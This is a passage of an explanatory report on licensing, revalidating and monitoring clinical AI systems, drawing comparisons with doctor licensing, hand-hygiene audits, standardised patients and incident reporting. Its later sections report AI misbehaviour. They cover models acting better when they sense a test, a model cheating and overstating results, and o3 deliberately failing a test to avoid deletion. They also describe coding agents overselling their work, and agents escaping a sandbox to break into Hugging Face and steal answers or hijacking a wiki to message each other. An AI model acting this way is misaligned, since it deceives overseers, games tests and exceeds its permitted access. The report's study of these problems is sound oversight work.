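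The supervised period should reveal more. Bressman and colleagues would also have each hospital's AI committee decide what the system may do there, according to Penn LDI's comparison with human licensing. The committee could switch the system off if its results fell below a set level. American hospitals grant privileges to doctors in a similar way. Both teams want a new federal body in charge, partly so that developers don't have to deal with 50 states.

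### Licences that outlast the model

Yearly renewal would be frequent for a doctor, but many model versions don't last much longer than a year. The dates below come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's published lists of retired models. The last column assumes that a version got its licence six months after release. That is fairly quick for an exam and a supervised pilot, given that Doctronic's service in Utah was still in its first phase of supervision four months after launch.

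| Version | Released | Retired from its maker's service | Lifetime | Yearly renewals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 preview | February 2025 | July 2025 | Under 5 months | None; retired before licensing |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, second version | October 2024 | October 2025 | 12 months | None |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 months | None |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | January 2026 | 22 months | One |

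No version in the table would have come close to a five-year revalidation. Even the application could take up much of a short-lived version's time in service. Under the Cicero Institute's bill, officials have 30 days to check that an application is complete and another 90 to decide it. If OpenAI had applied on the day it released GPT-4.5 and the state had used all 120 days, the company would have withdrawn the model about two weeks after getting the licence. The bill also automatically gives the applicant a temporary licence if the state misses its deadline, provided a company official swears that it meets the minimum requirements.

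Narrow medical tools seem to change much less often. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that manufacturers had reported retraining on new data for fewer than 2% of AI devices on the US market. A yearly renewal could work well for a scan reader that keeps the same weights for five years, but it would work badly for a system built on a general-purpose model that its maker replaces every year.

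A single product name can also cover several versions of a model. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and, by its own account, made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the following year, each involving new training. A one-year licence for "GPT-4o" issued at launch would have covered nearly all of that period, as well as the April 2025 update that made the model more flattering, which OpenAI began to withdraw after three days.

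An examiner who tested GPT-4o on a randomly chosen day that year would have had less than a 1% chance of encountering that version. A renewal in March or May would have missed it. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users at the time. A surgeon's judgement can also fail suddenly, after a stroke for example, but the surgeon can operate on only a handful of patients before colleagues notice.

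Even when a fault persists, a yearly check would come an average of six months after it appears, assuming faults are equally likely to appear at any time. In six months, a system that handles 10,000 cases a day would handle about 1.8 million.

### The weights, the system or the company

The three plans in the earlier table license different things. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) summarises a proposal by Bressman and colleagues in which the developer would seek a licence for the base model and define the skills it needs. The advantage is precision, because a set of weights is a file and a regulator can check that it hasn't changed by computing a short code from it, called a hash. If even one number in the file changes, the hash will almost certainly be different.

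But identical weights can behave differently when another part of the system changes. OpenAI first responded to GPT-4o's flattery by rewriting the model's standing instructions late on a Sunday night, which by its account reduced much of the harm. The weights stayed the same until Monday, when OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

Licensing the weights would also encourage a developer to use one version everywhere, even where local training would help. In an experiment with models that detect pneumothorax, Wu and colleagues found that performance could fall by as much as 0.18 at a new hospital, on the same scale on which Epic's sepsis model scored 0.63. Retraining on the new hospital's data recovered the loss but made the model considerably worse at the original hospital, so a national exam could not have identified one version that was best for both.

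Licensing the deployed system comes closer to covering what patients encounter. Bergman argued that the risk in clinical care "lives at the deployment layer", and the licence he proposed would apply in one setting. But if 200 hospitals used the same model and each changed its instructions once a month, a regulator would have 2,400 altered systems to check each year. It could keep up only if software did most of the testing and people looked at the results that had changed.

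A company lasts longer than any of its models and can keep records, carry insurance and answer a regulator's questions. The Cicero Institute's bill therefore licenses the company, but this makes it easy to replace the model. The bill limits the company to work that fits the tested specifications of the model it submitted, but it has no procedure for approving a different model, and a yearly report could come eleven months after the switch.

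The bill requires companies to save every version of their systems for two years, including the weights and instructions, so that officials can reconstruct how the system handled a particular patient. But it exempts parts that the company can't access and gives general-purpose language models as an example. A company that rents its model from OpenAI or Google could save its own instructions but not the model. An official who tried to replay a fatal case two years later might have to use a different model, which could give a different answer.

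Aviation regulators separately approve the design of an aircraft, each individual aircraft and the airline. In medicine, a regulator could similarly license the company and test each model version, while the hospital decided whether its own deployed system was fit for its patients. Bressman and colleagues propose something close to this with their local committees. A committee would need to know whenever the supplier changed anything, and the yearly rerun of the tests they propose would not by itself provide that information.

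### Re-examination after a change

Certain changes, rather than a fixed date, can trigger a new review. For medical devices in the United States, the trigger can be a change that falls outside the manufacturer's predetermined change control plan. *Beyond the Algorithm*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that this plan describes updates to a model in advance, and that once the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without fresh approval.

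The maker of a pneumothorax tool, for example, might plan to retrain it on images from new brands of X-ray machine and promise to release the new version only if it still found at least 90% of cases in a fixed test. If the company then wanted the tool to detect broken ribs too, it would have to go back to the FDA.

Dattani reports that Bressman and colleagues consider these plans a poor match for generative models, which developers update often and can change in ways nobody listed. A plan to "improve helpfulness" could have covered the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

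The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for systems it classes as high-risk. The developer must repeat the required assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes the developer specified at the start don't count. Under the timetable EU negotiators agreed in May 2026, the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

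Under either scheme, the company usually has to judge first whether a change is big enough to matter. OpenAI later said it hadn't announced the April update beforehand because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. A rule requiring review only of changes the developer considered major might well have missed it. Reviewing every change avoids this problem only if the review measures the right thing, and OpenAI's own tests did not.

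*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement for AI systems that check credit applications. The weights stay fixed, and the system may change only its instructions, its use of tools and the way it combines standard steps. Reviewers can compare two sets of instructions line by line, whereas retraining alters the weights in ways nobody can break down into named changes. Each proposed change must reduce errors on past cases and break no more than 0.5% of the cases the current version gets right.

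Akhtyamov tested the rule in a simulation, using simple programs instead of language models. Over 90 runs, the rule accepted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none of the 144 increased errors on a separate set of cases. Akhtyamov then replaced it with a looser rule that accepted any change after which staff saw fewer errors. The looser rule let through 309 harmful changes, and in 49 of the runs the system ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. Staff in the simulation checked every flag but only 5% of the cases the system cleared, so a system that simply flagged fewer cases seemed to be improving.

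### Knowing that something has changed

A change to the system can trigger revalidation only if someone knows about it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed giving individual running copies of an AI system identifiers, which could be linked to information such as test results and past incidents. For medicine, the identifier would need to include a hash of everything the supplier controls, from the weights to the filters. A hospital's software could then compare the current hash with the one on the certificate and alert the AI committee if they differed.

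This works less well when the supplier rents the model from another company. Akhtyamov acknowledges that a hash of the instructions won't detect a change the owner makes to the model itself. The paper suggests fixing the model version by contract where possible and regularly asking the system the same set of questions (canary probes). If a hidden change altered the answers to 1% of questions like these, a random set of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one question whose answer had changed. The hospital would also have to distinguish real changes from ordinary variation in the model's wording, perhaps by comparing only the decision in each answer, such as whether to send the patient to hospital.

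Triggers and fixed dates detect different problems.

| What happens | Yearly renewal | Review after each change |
|---|---|---|
| A bad update stays in use for three days | Very unlikely to reveal it | Can stop it before release |
| The owner of a rented model changes it without notice | May reveal it months later | No review, unless canary probes reveal the change |
| The hospital starts treating sicker patients | Can reveal worse performance, if examiners use recent local cases | No review, because the software is the same |
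| Doctors adopt a new guideline | Can reveal outdated advice, if examiners have updated the test | No review, because the software is the same |
| Many small changes add up | Can reveal the total, if examiners compare the system with the original version | May approve every one |

Akhtyamov's strict rule compares each new version with the one before, so small changes can still add up to a large one. If 20 successive changes each broke 0.5% of the cases that were still right, the final version would get about 9.5% of the original version's correct cases wrong. It might correct more cases than that elsewhere, but the patients who lost out could all belong to one group. A yearly comparison with the original version would show the accumulated change.

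The guideline example matters because doctors hear about new guidelines from colleagues and journals, while a model's fixed weights don't update when guidelines change. A supplier can give the system a database to search, but someone also has to update the test. When Akhtyamov changed the rule that the simulated system had to follow but kept the old test answers, the test rejected every proposed change to the system, including those that would have adapted it correctly.

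*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (Liu and Liu, 2026) recommends a broader set of triggers for reviewing clinical AI. Hospitals would review a system after a material change in its model, supplier, data, patients, purpose or degree of autonomy, or in the way staff use it. Someone outside the team that runs the system could also call a review. These triggers would cover the hospital with sicker patients only if somebody noticed the change, so a fixed review date is useful for catching changes that people miss.

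The interval needn't be the same for every system. The Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, has proposed testing AI devices periodically at gradually lengthening intervals, so that unstable devices are identified early and stable ones need less testing. This would suit a lung-nodule tool that stays the same for years. For a system that gets a new version every two months, each update would have to restart the schedule, and if the first test came after three months, every version would be replaced before it was tested.

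## Whether conduct under assessment predicts ordinary conduct

A revalidation test shows only how an AI system behaves while someone is testing it, no matter how often a regulator repeats the test, and patients use the system the rest of the time. Hospitals have the same problem with their staff, and have measured it by counting how often staff clean their hands.

### Clean hands when someone is watching

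Hospitals usually check hand hygiene by sending a trained observer to a ward to record how often staff clean their hands when they should. If staff behave better because they know someone is watching, this is called the Hawthorne effect. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, a 2024 review, cites a study in which adherence measured by direct observation was three times as high as adherence measured by an automated monitoring system.

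*The long-term impact of immediate verbal feedback of hand hygiene compliance* reports how often staff in an intensive care unit cleaned their hands, as recorded by visible observers and by covert video. The study lists five kinds of moment separately, such as before touching a patient and after contact with body fluids. Across all five, the 2017 video shows staff cleaning their hands on 148 of 357 occasions, or 41%. Visible observers recorded 64% between January 2018 and May 2019, and covert video in 2019–2020 showed 42%. The gap of about 22 percentage points isn't a pure measure of the Hawthorne effect, because the visible observers may have seen a different mix of moments.

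Some of the visible observers also told staff on the spot what they had missed. On the later video, staff cleaned their hands much more often before sterile procedures than in 2017 (52%, up from 13%) but much less often before touching a patient (33%, down from 55%), and the overall rate showed neither change.

Hospitals can observe staff covertly without cameras. A year-long programme at a hospital in Taiwan used medical students as the observers, since they have another reason to be on a ward (Pan, Tien and colleagues, 2013, *Compliance of Health Care Workers with Hand Hygiene Practices*).

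According to the 2024 review, the effect of observation depends on how many opportunities there are to observe, how low compliance was to begin with and how easy it is to comply, so a hospital can't simply subtract 22 points from every visible audit. Of these factors, ease is probably the most important for other kinds of assessment. Being watched can prompt a nurse to clean their hands immediately, but it can't make a radiologist better at finding tumours. Observation should therefore distort measures of care and effort more than measures of skill.

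### Actors who pose as patients

An unannounced standardised patient is an actor who visits clinics posing as an ordinary patient and presents the same scripted case to every doctor. *Irrational Use of Medicine in the Treatment of Presumptive Asthma* describes how researchers prepared five women in their mid-twenties to visit rural clinics in south-western China. After a hospital checked that they were healthy, the women trained for about two weeks to describe the symptoms consistently and to refuse invasive procedures with set phrases. Because the researchers write the case, they know the right treatment and don't have to adjust for how ill each doctor's patients are.

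The method can also separate what doctors know from what they do. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* explains that the actor visits the doctor first. Later, a survey team describes the same case to the same doctor, says that it is hypothetical, and asks what the doctor would do. In studies in China and India, the patient had had a cough and fever for two or three weeks and might have tuberculosis. The doctor should order a chest X-ray or a sputum test, or refer the patient.

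*Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* reports that doctors said they would order tuberculosis tests for a hypothetical patient more often than they ordered them for actors posing as patients. The difference was 47 percentage points in China and 62 in Delhi. The doctors also gave the actors more unnecessary medicines than they said they would. Researchers call this difference the know-do gap.

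Being watched is only one possible cause of the gap between what clinicians say they would do and what they do. They may also act differently in practice because a real patient may hope for medicine and a real X-ray takes time to arrange. Whatever its cause, the gap is a reason for caution about licensing examinations for AI, which also test what the candidate says it would do.

Actors posing as patients can describe a cough, but they can't produce a shadow on an X-ray, and they take up appointments. Doctors may also have to agree in advance. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* (Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues, 2020) reports that 59 of 64 clinicians at 22 practices in New Jersey volunteered. Volunteers know that an actor may come, and the five clinicians who didn't volunteer may have been the ones whose practice most needed checking.

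### Whether a model notices, and whether it says so

Evaluation awareness is a model's judgment, correct or not, that it is being tested. A model can make this judgment without mentioning it, and can mention it without behaving differently. Researchers therefore need to measure the judgment, the mention of it and any change in behavior separately.

Evaluators can measure whether a model notices that it is being tested by asking it to distinguish tests from real use, or by looking for patterns in its internal activity associated with being tested. They can measure whether it says so by searching its answers and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Measuring whether it acts differently as a result is harder, because evaluators have to change whether the model believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same.

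The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many leading models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, and cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's own figures for the same model in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* discusses GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. O’Brien gives AISI's results for an older Claude model in *Evaluation Awareness*. The percentages vary widely because the tests counted different things.

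| Model | Share | What the test counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 96% | Runs of one pre-release test in which the model considered whether it was being evaluated | AISI |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% | Audit transcripts in which internal signs of awareness were connected to a particular choice | cheema |
| GPT-6 Astra | At least 50% | Runs of one test in which the model reasoned in writing about how it would be graded | *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* |
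| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | Evaluations that the model correctly identified | O’Brien |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | Interactions in which the model disclosed that it was aware of being evaluated | O’Brien |

The 96% is the share of runs in which the question came up, whatever the model concluded. The 43% comes from a stricter procedure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the awareness was connected to something the model chose to do. Anthropic reported 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5 on the same scale, so comparing the 43% with those figures is more informative than comparing it with AISI's 96%.

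OpenAI's figure is for "metagaming", which the company defines broadly as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task. Reasoning about how a user will rate an answer could count as metagaming even if the model does not treat the exchange as a possible test.

None of these figures shows how often the model suspects a test when it is talking to a real patient. If a model suspected a test in 96% of tests and 90% of ordinary conversations, it might behave much the same in both. If it suspected a test in only 5% of ordinary conversations, good behaviour that depended on suspicion would mostly disappear after release. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that validating any measure of evaluation awareness, even one taken from inside the model, requires data from deployment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) did examine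 whether models could tell evaluation scenarios from deployment ones, and how inclined they were to do so.

A model's statements are a poor guide to what it notices. Opus 4.6 identified more evaluations than its predecessor (80% against 72%) but disclosed its awareness less often (2.3% against 11%). An overseer who read only the transcripts would have concluded that awareness was falling. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes another case, in which an earlier Mythos model behaved as if it knew about a test but showed no sign of this in its chain of thought.

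### Whether awareness changes what a model does

Researchers can sometimes weaken the internal patterns linked to test awareness and see whether a model's conduct changes. Hobbhahn's 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved more when researchers weakened these patterns. This is better evidence that test awareness affects conduct than a transcript in which a model mentions a test and then behaves well, because the model might have behaved well anyway.

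*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a simpler experiment, in which Claude Fable 5.2 had an easy way to cheat on a task. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

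The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls the results very tentative, but they suggest that a test could be badly misleading. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of peralice's traps, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system. It also seemed to overstate its results about as often as Opus 5.5.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied had lower success rates in tests than on similar decisions in real use. The decisions arose in long tasks, when an AI agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond.

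Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its performance unless it was also told what the evaluation was for. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved performance substantially in opposite directions. The models with the largest gaps also stated a wrong objective most often. For example, a model might mistake a test of whether it respects restrictions for a test of persistence, and continue when it should stop.

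This may explain why peralice's sentence had such a large effect on Fable 5.2. It disclosed both that there was a test and that the test measured behaviour, which nearly gives away the objective. Similarly, a nurse who sees an observer with a hand-washing checklist knows what to do, while one who thinks the visitor is inspecting the fire exits has no particular reason to wash more often.

Awareness of being assessed can also distort tests of skill if the model has a reason to do badly. O'Brien describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 model found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed. Few doctors would fail an exam on purpose, so medicine offers little guidance here.

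For the newest models, test results often fit two explanations. In one OpenAI test, GPT-6 Astra never took bait that an older model, Sol, took in most runs. Astra reasoned about grading in at least half of its runs, which could explain why it avoided the bait. But it also avoided the bait when it wrote nothing about grading, so either its training had worked or it had detected the test without writing about it. After publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning to it that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

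XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a similar disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether newer Claude models behaved better in a set of tests because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Both explanations predict good behaviour in the tests, so repeating the tests can't settle the question. Settling it would take evidence from ordinary use, or an experiment that changes the models' awareness of being evaluated. cheema's main complaint about Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 is that it gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

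### Getting closer to ordinary use

Overseers can study real use directly or try to make their tests resemble it. Most of the options have a medical counterpart, and each has a drawback.

| Method | Medical counterpart | Cost in privacy | Cost in validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample real use | Audit of routine records, or covert observation | Reviewers see what patients wrote or, with video, what happened to them | Nobody knows the right answer in advance, and each system meets different cases |
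| Replay real conversations with a new model | None, since a doctor can't redo last year's clinic | The developer must keep and reuse conversations, which may identify people even without their names | Patients can't react to the new answers |
| Send scripted patients through the live service | Unannounced standardised patients | Almost none | Covers only the cases someone has written, and a script may look artificial |
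| Make tests more realistic | Simulated emergencies | Small if the data are invented, larger if they come from real records | Testers can't be sure the model took the test for real use |

Sampling ordinary conduct works better for models than for doctors in one respect. Schwartz and colleagues sent actors posing as patients to clinics, partly because medical records don't always show important differences in how doctors perform. A model's log can contain every word of the conversation, and reading it afterwards gives the model no extra clue during the conversation that it is being assessed.

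Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used this approach on 8,600 sessions in which AI agents wrote software. One behaviour studied was overselling, such as claiming to have converted all the tests after deleting an unconverted one. A language model drafted a scoring guide from a description and some annotated examples, and the researchers revised it by hand. A model judge then marked whether each session contained the behaviour, whether the call was difficult, and whether the case was severe, meaning that the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences.

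Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of the public sessions but only 0.1% of the sessions from Transluce, which did the study. A rate from one group of users may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in another. Zhang warns against using the figures to rank models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. Standardised patients avoid this problem by presenting every clinician with the same case.

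OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* replays conversations from a recent deployment, with identifying details removed, and has a candidate model continue them from the same starting point. This allows a fair comparison on real cases, and the real openings should contain fewer signs of a test. But as with Doctronic's logs, no patient is there to answer a new question, so replay is a better check on single replies than on a whole consultation.

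Using public conversations would intrude less on privacy. OpenAI took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and had five of its models write new final replies. It then compared the rates of 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour in those replies with its best estimates from private use, because people now use AI differently from when many of the public conversations took place. A hospital or regulator relying on public data would therefore still need someone with access to recent private data to check that the two agree.

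Making tests more realistic requires less private data. AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployment settings to make tests harder for models to recognise. OpenAI has found that implausible data or responses from software tools can give a test away, so a simulated patient for a prescription service would need a believable dispensing history as well as a believable story. But a model may detect a test without mentioning it in its output, and the results for Opus 4.6 suggest that the lack of any mention is weak evidence that the model didn't detect the test.

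The state could also send scripted patients to a service like Doctronic's through its ordinary app, which would cost far less than sending actors to clinics. It would have to arrange test identities and pharmacy records, and make sure no pharmacy dispensed the drugs. It could then present each case twice, once in the live service and once in a formal test. If the system asked about bleeding in 98% of the tests but only 80% of the live visits, the state would estimate the gap for that question at 18 points. Measuring the gap to within about five points would take a few hundred visits of each kind, and the state would need new scripts whenever the old ones became recognisable.

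## Reporting incidents and learning from single cases

Scripted patients can reveal only the problems that someone thought to script. Staff and patients come across other problems by accident, and a health service learns about them only if someone files a report and someone else acts on it. AI developers now have similar reporting duties, and they, rather than their models, have reason to fear a report. Unlike a doctor, a model can go through the same case again.

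### From a report to a changed practice

A nurse in an English hospital finds that a patient who needs oxygen is breathing ordinary air, because someone connected the tube to the wrong wall outlet. The nurse records this in the hospital's software, which sends a copy to the national service. The hospital decides whether to investigate, while NHS England's safety team looks for the same hazard in reports from elsewhere. If the hazard is serious enough, the team issues a National Patient Safety Alert to tell every hospital what to do and by when.

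The first alert about this mistake, in 2016, told hospitals to cover the air outlets or put away the fittings that attach to them between uses. Staff kept connecting patients to air, so a second alert in 2021 told hospitals to buy equipment that doesn't need piped air and to seal outlets off. The second instruction is safer because it doesn't rely on staff remembering to cover outlets or put fittings away.

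The US Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA jet descended too early on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

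The reporting system opened in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots, pays for it, but NASA runs it, so reports go to an organisation that can't punish anyone. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends in an account, and at least two analysts read it. If it describes an urgent hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, they alert the FAA or the airport, which decides what to change. The analysts may phone the reporter for details. They then remove the names, return the slip that identifies the reporter, and add the account to a public database. A monthly bulletin retells some of the accounts for other crews.

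If a pilot breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days, the FAA will normally not fine them or suspend their licence. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or pilots with a recent violation.

### How much never gets reported

Researchers can measure under-reporting by reading patients' records and checking whether anyone reported the harm they find. Ali Baba-Akbari Sari and colleagues (2007) did this for 1,006 admissions to one hospital in *Sensitivity of Routine System for Reporting Patient Safety Incidents in an NHS Hospital*. An incident had harmed the patient in 110 admissions, and the reporting system had picked up six of these. The system also contained 21 incidents of various kinds that the reviewers had not found in the records.

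The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has used the same approach nationally. In 2012, its *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* estimated that hospitals' reporting systems had captured 14% of the events that harmed patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. Staff had not thought another 61% of the events were reportable. They had not reported the remaining 25% either, although they usually reported events of that kind.

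The latest study follows patients from October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospital Identification of Patient Harm Events* (2023) explains that medical reviewers first identified the harm, and investigators then traced each event in the hospital's own systems. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals missed 49% of 266 events, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%. That leaves 94 events, or 35%, that hospitals definitely knew about. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, attributes many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm.

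Reporting may have improved since the earlier study, but the two figures aren't quite comparable. The 14% figure covered only incident reports, while the newer study also included events that hospitals had found through other kinds of surveillance. Hospitals investigated few of the 94 events they captured and made changes after even fewer. According to a companion memo from HHS OIG, hospitals had to report only 15 of the 94 to an outside body.

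A count of reports is a poor guide to safety. A hospital with 100 harmful events that reports 15% of them files 15 reports. A safer hospital with 60 events that reports half of them files 30, so it looks twice as dangerous by report count.

### Honest mistakes and recklessness

Staff who expect punishment have good reason not to report incidents. Promising never to punish anyone would solve that problem but would also protect dangerous people. Safety specialists call the compromise "just culture", and David Marx set it out for hospitals in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001). A nurse who picks up the wrong one of two similar vials has made an honest error, and the manager should offer support and separate the vials. A nurse who has stopped double-checking doses because everyone on the ward is busy has drifted into a risky habit and needs coaching. Discipline is for someone who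 knows an action is seriously dangerous and does it anyway.

Managers often have trouble telling these apart, so NHS England's guide for them includes a substitution test, an idea from the psychologist James Reason. The manager considers whether a colleague with similar training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing the nurse won't protect future patients.

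Denmark provides some evidence that protecting people who report incidents increases reporting. A 2001 law made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and free from punishment, but allowed punishment for failing to report. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international aviation safety group, says that reports rose from 15 in the year before the new system to 980 in its first year. Much of the increase came from controllers reporting a wider range of events. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose only from about 15 to between 40 and 50.

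### What case review can establish

Once a hospital knows about an incident, it has to work out why it happened. In a morbidity and mortality meeting, colleagues do this in half an hour at most. For serious events, many hospitals have used root cause analysis, which can take weeks. A team builds a timeline from records and interviews, then asks why each step went wrong until it reaches causes the hospital can change. If a patient got the wrong drug because two vials looked alike, the team might find that the pharmacy had changed supplier and that nobody checks new packaging. The team then recommends changes, and the hospital is supposed to check that they worked.

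Root cause analyses often produce weak recommendations. *Our Current Approach to Root Cause Analysis* (Kathryn Kellogg and colleagues, 2017) examined 302 analyses from one American hospital over eight years. Training was the most common recommendation, at 20%, and another 15% reinforced an existing policy. The same types of event kept happening. England has since stopped requiring root cause analysis for every serious incident, and lets hospitals concentrate on the incidents they expect to learn most from.

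Knowing how a case ended also distorts people's judgement of it, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. Robert Caplan and colleagues (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of cases in which a patient had come to harm. Two versions of each case were identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The anaesthetists rated the care as appropriate 31 percentage points less often when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one.

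Reviewers disagree even when the outcome is the same. In *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001), Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer had 14 doctors review 111 deaths and judge whether better care could have prevented them. The reliability of two reviewers' average rating was 0.34, where 1 is perfect. By the standard formula for combining raters, a hospital would need about 16 reviewers for each death to reach 0.8. Case review is therefore a bad way to decide whether one doctor was at fault, though it is still a good way to find hazards.

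### What developers must report

Two laws already require some AI developers to report incidents. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems (Article 73) and for the most powerful general-purpose models, which it describes as having systemic risk (Article 55). California's SB 53 covers companies that train frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the laws' definitions and deadlines.

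| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | "Without undue delay" |
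| SB 53 | Frontier developers, to California's Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain kinds of deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Article 73 may have little practical effect at first. The EU has postponed chapter III, sections 1 to 3, of the AI Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Those sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so until they apply, Article 73 may cover hardly any systems. For AI that already counts as a medical device, the only reporting duty Article 73 adds is for breaches of fundamental rights. Deaths and injuries go through the existing reporting system for devices.

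Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* reports that, under the EU's draft guidance, hospitals that use a high-risk system will also have to tell the provider about a serious incident within 24 hours. The guidance warns that replacing components or altering logs could spoil the investigation. Because these systems are software, a hospital can fix a dangerous one without destroying the evidence if the supplier first saves an exact copy of everything involved.

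The first big test of California's law came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some safety filters off, inside a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access. AI agents running on the models found a previously unknown flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July, describing more than 17,000 automated actions. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible.

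OpenAI may not have had to report any of this to California. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm. The fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody could judge whether an incident meets these criteria without the details that a report should provide. Mission Local reported that a state official said at a hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". American hospitals also missed harm because they defined it too narrowly, but here the narrow definition is in the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that OpenAI wants a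 stronger law.

At least one company, OpenAI, has filed an incident report in Europe, after its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. A European Commission spokesperson confirmed the report but wouldn't say when OpenAI submitted it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The incident happened in the spring, but without the filing date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported it promptly.

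California has not said how many incident reports it has received. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential portal where developers and members of the public can file them. According to CalMatters (2025), the reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state may remove sensitive details even from the versions it gives legislators. Cal OES's first report to the Legislature is due on 1 January 2027. In August the chair of the responsible state Assembly committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

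### Near misses and the problem of counting

Most reports to NASA's aviation safety reporting system describe near misses. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used equivalent for AI. If an AI assistant drafts a prescription for a lethal dose and a pharmacist catches it, the developer may have no duty to report the error, even though the next pharmacist may miss the same one.

When many copies of a model share a fault, it is unclear what should count as one incident. If an assistant gives the same wrong advice in 4,000 conversations, an engineer may count one fault and a hospital 4,000 events. A useful report would give both figures, because they show how many faults the developer has to fix and how many patients someone has to contact.

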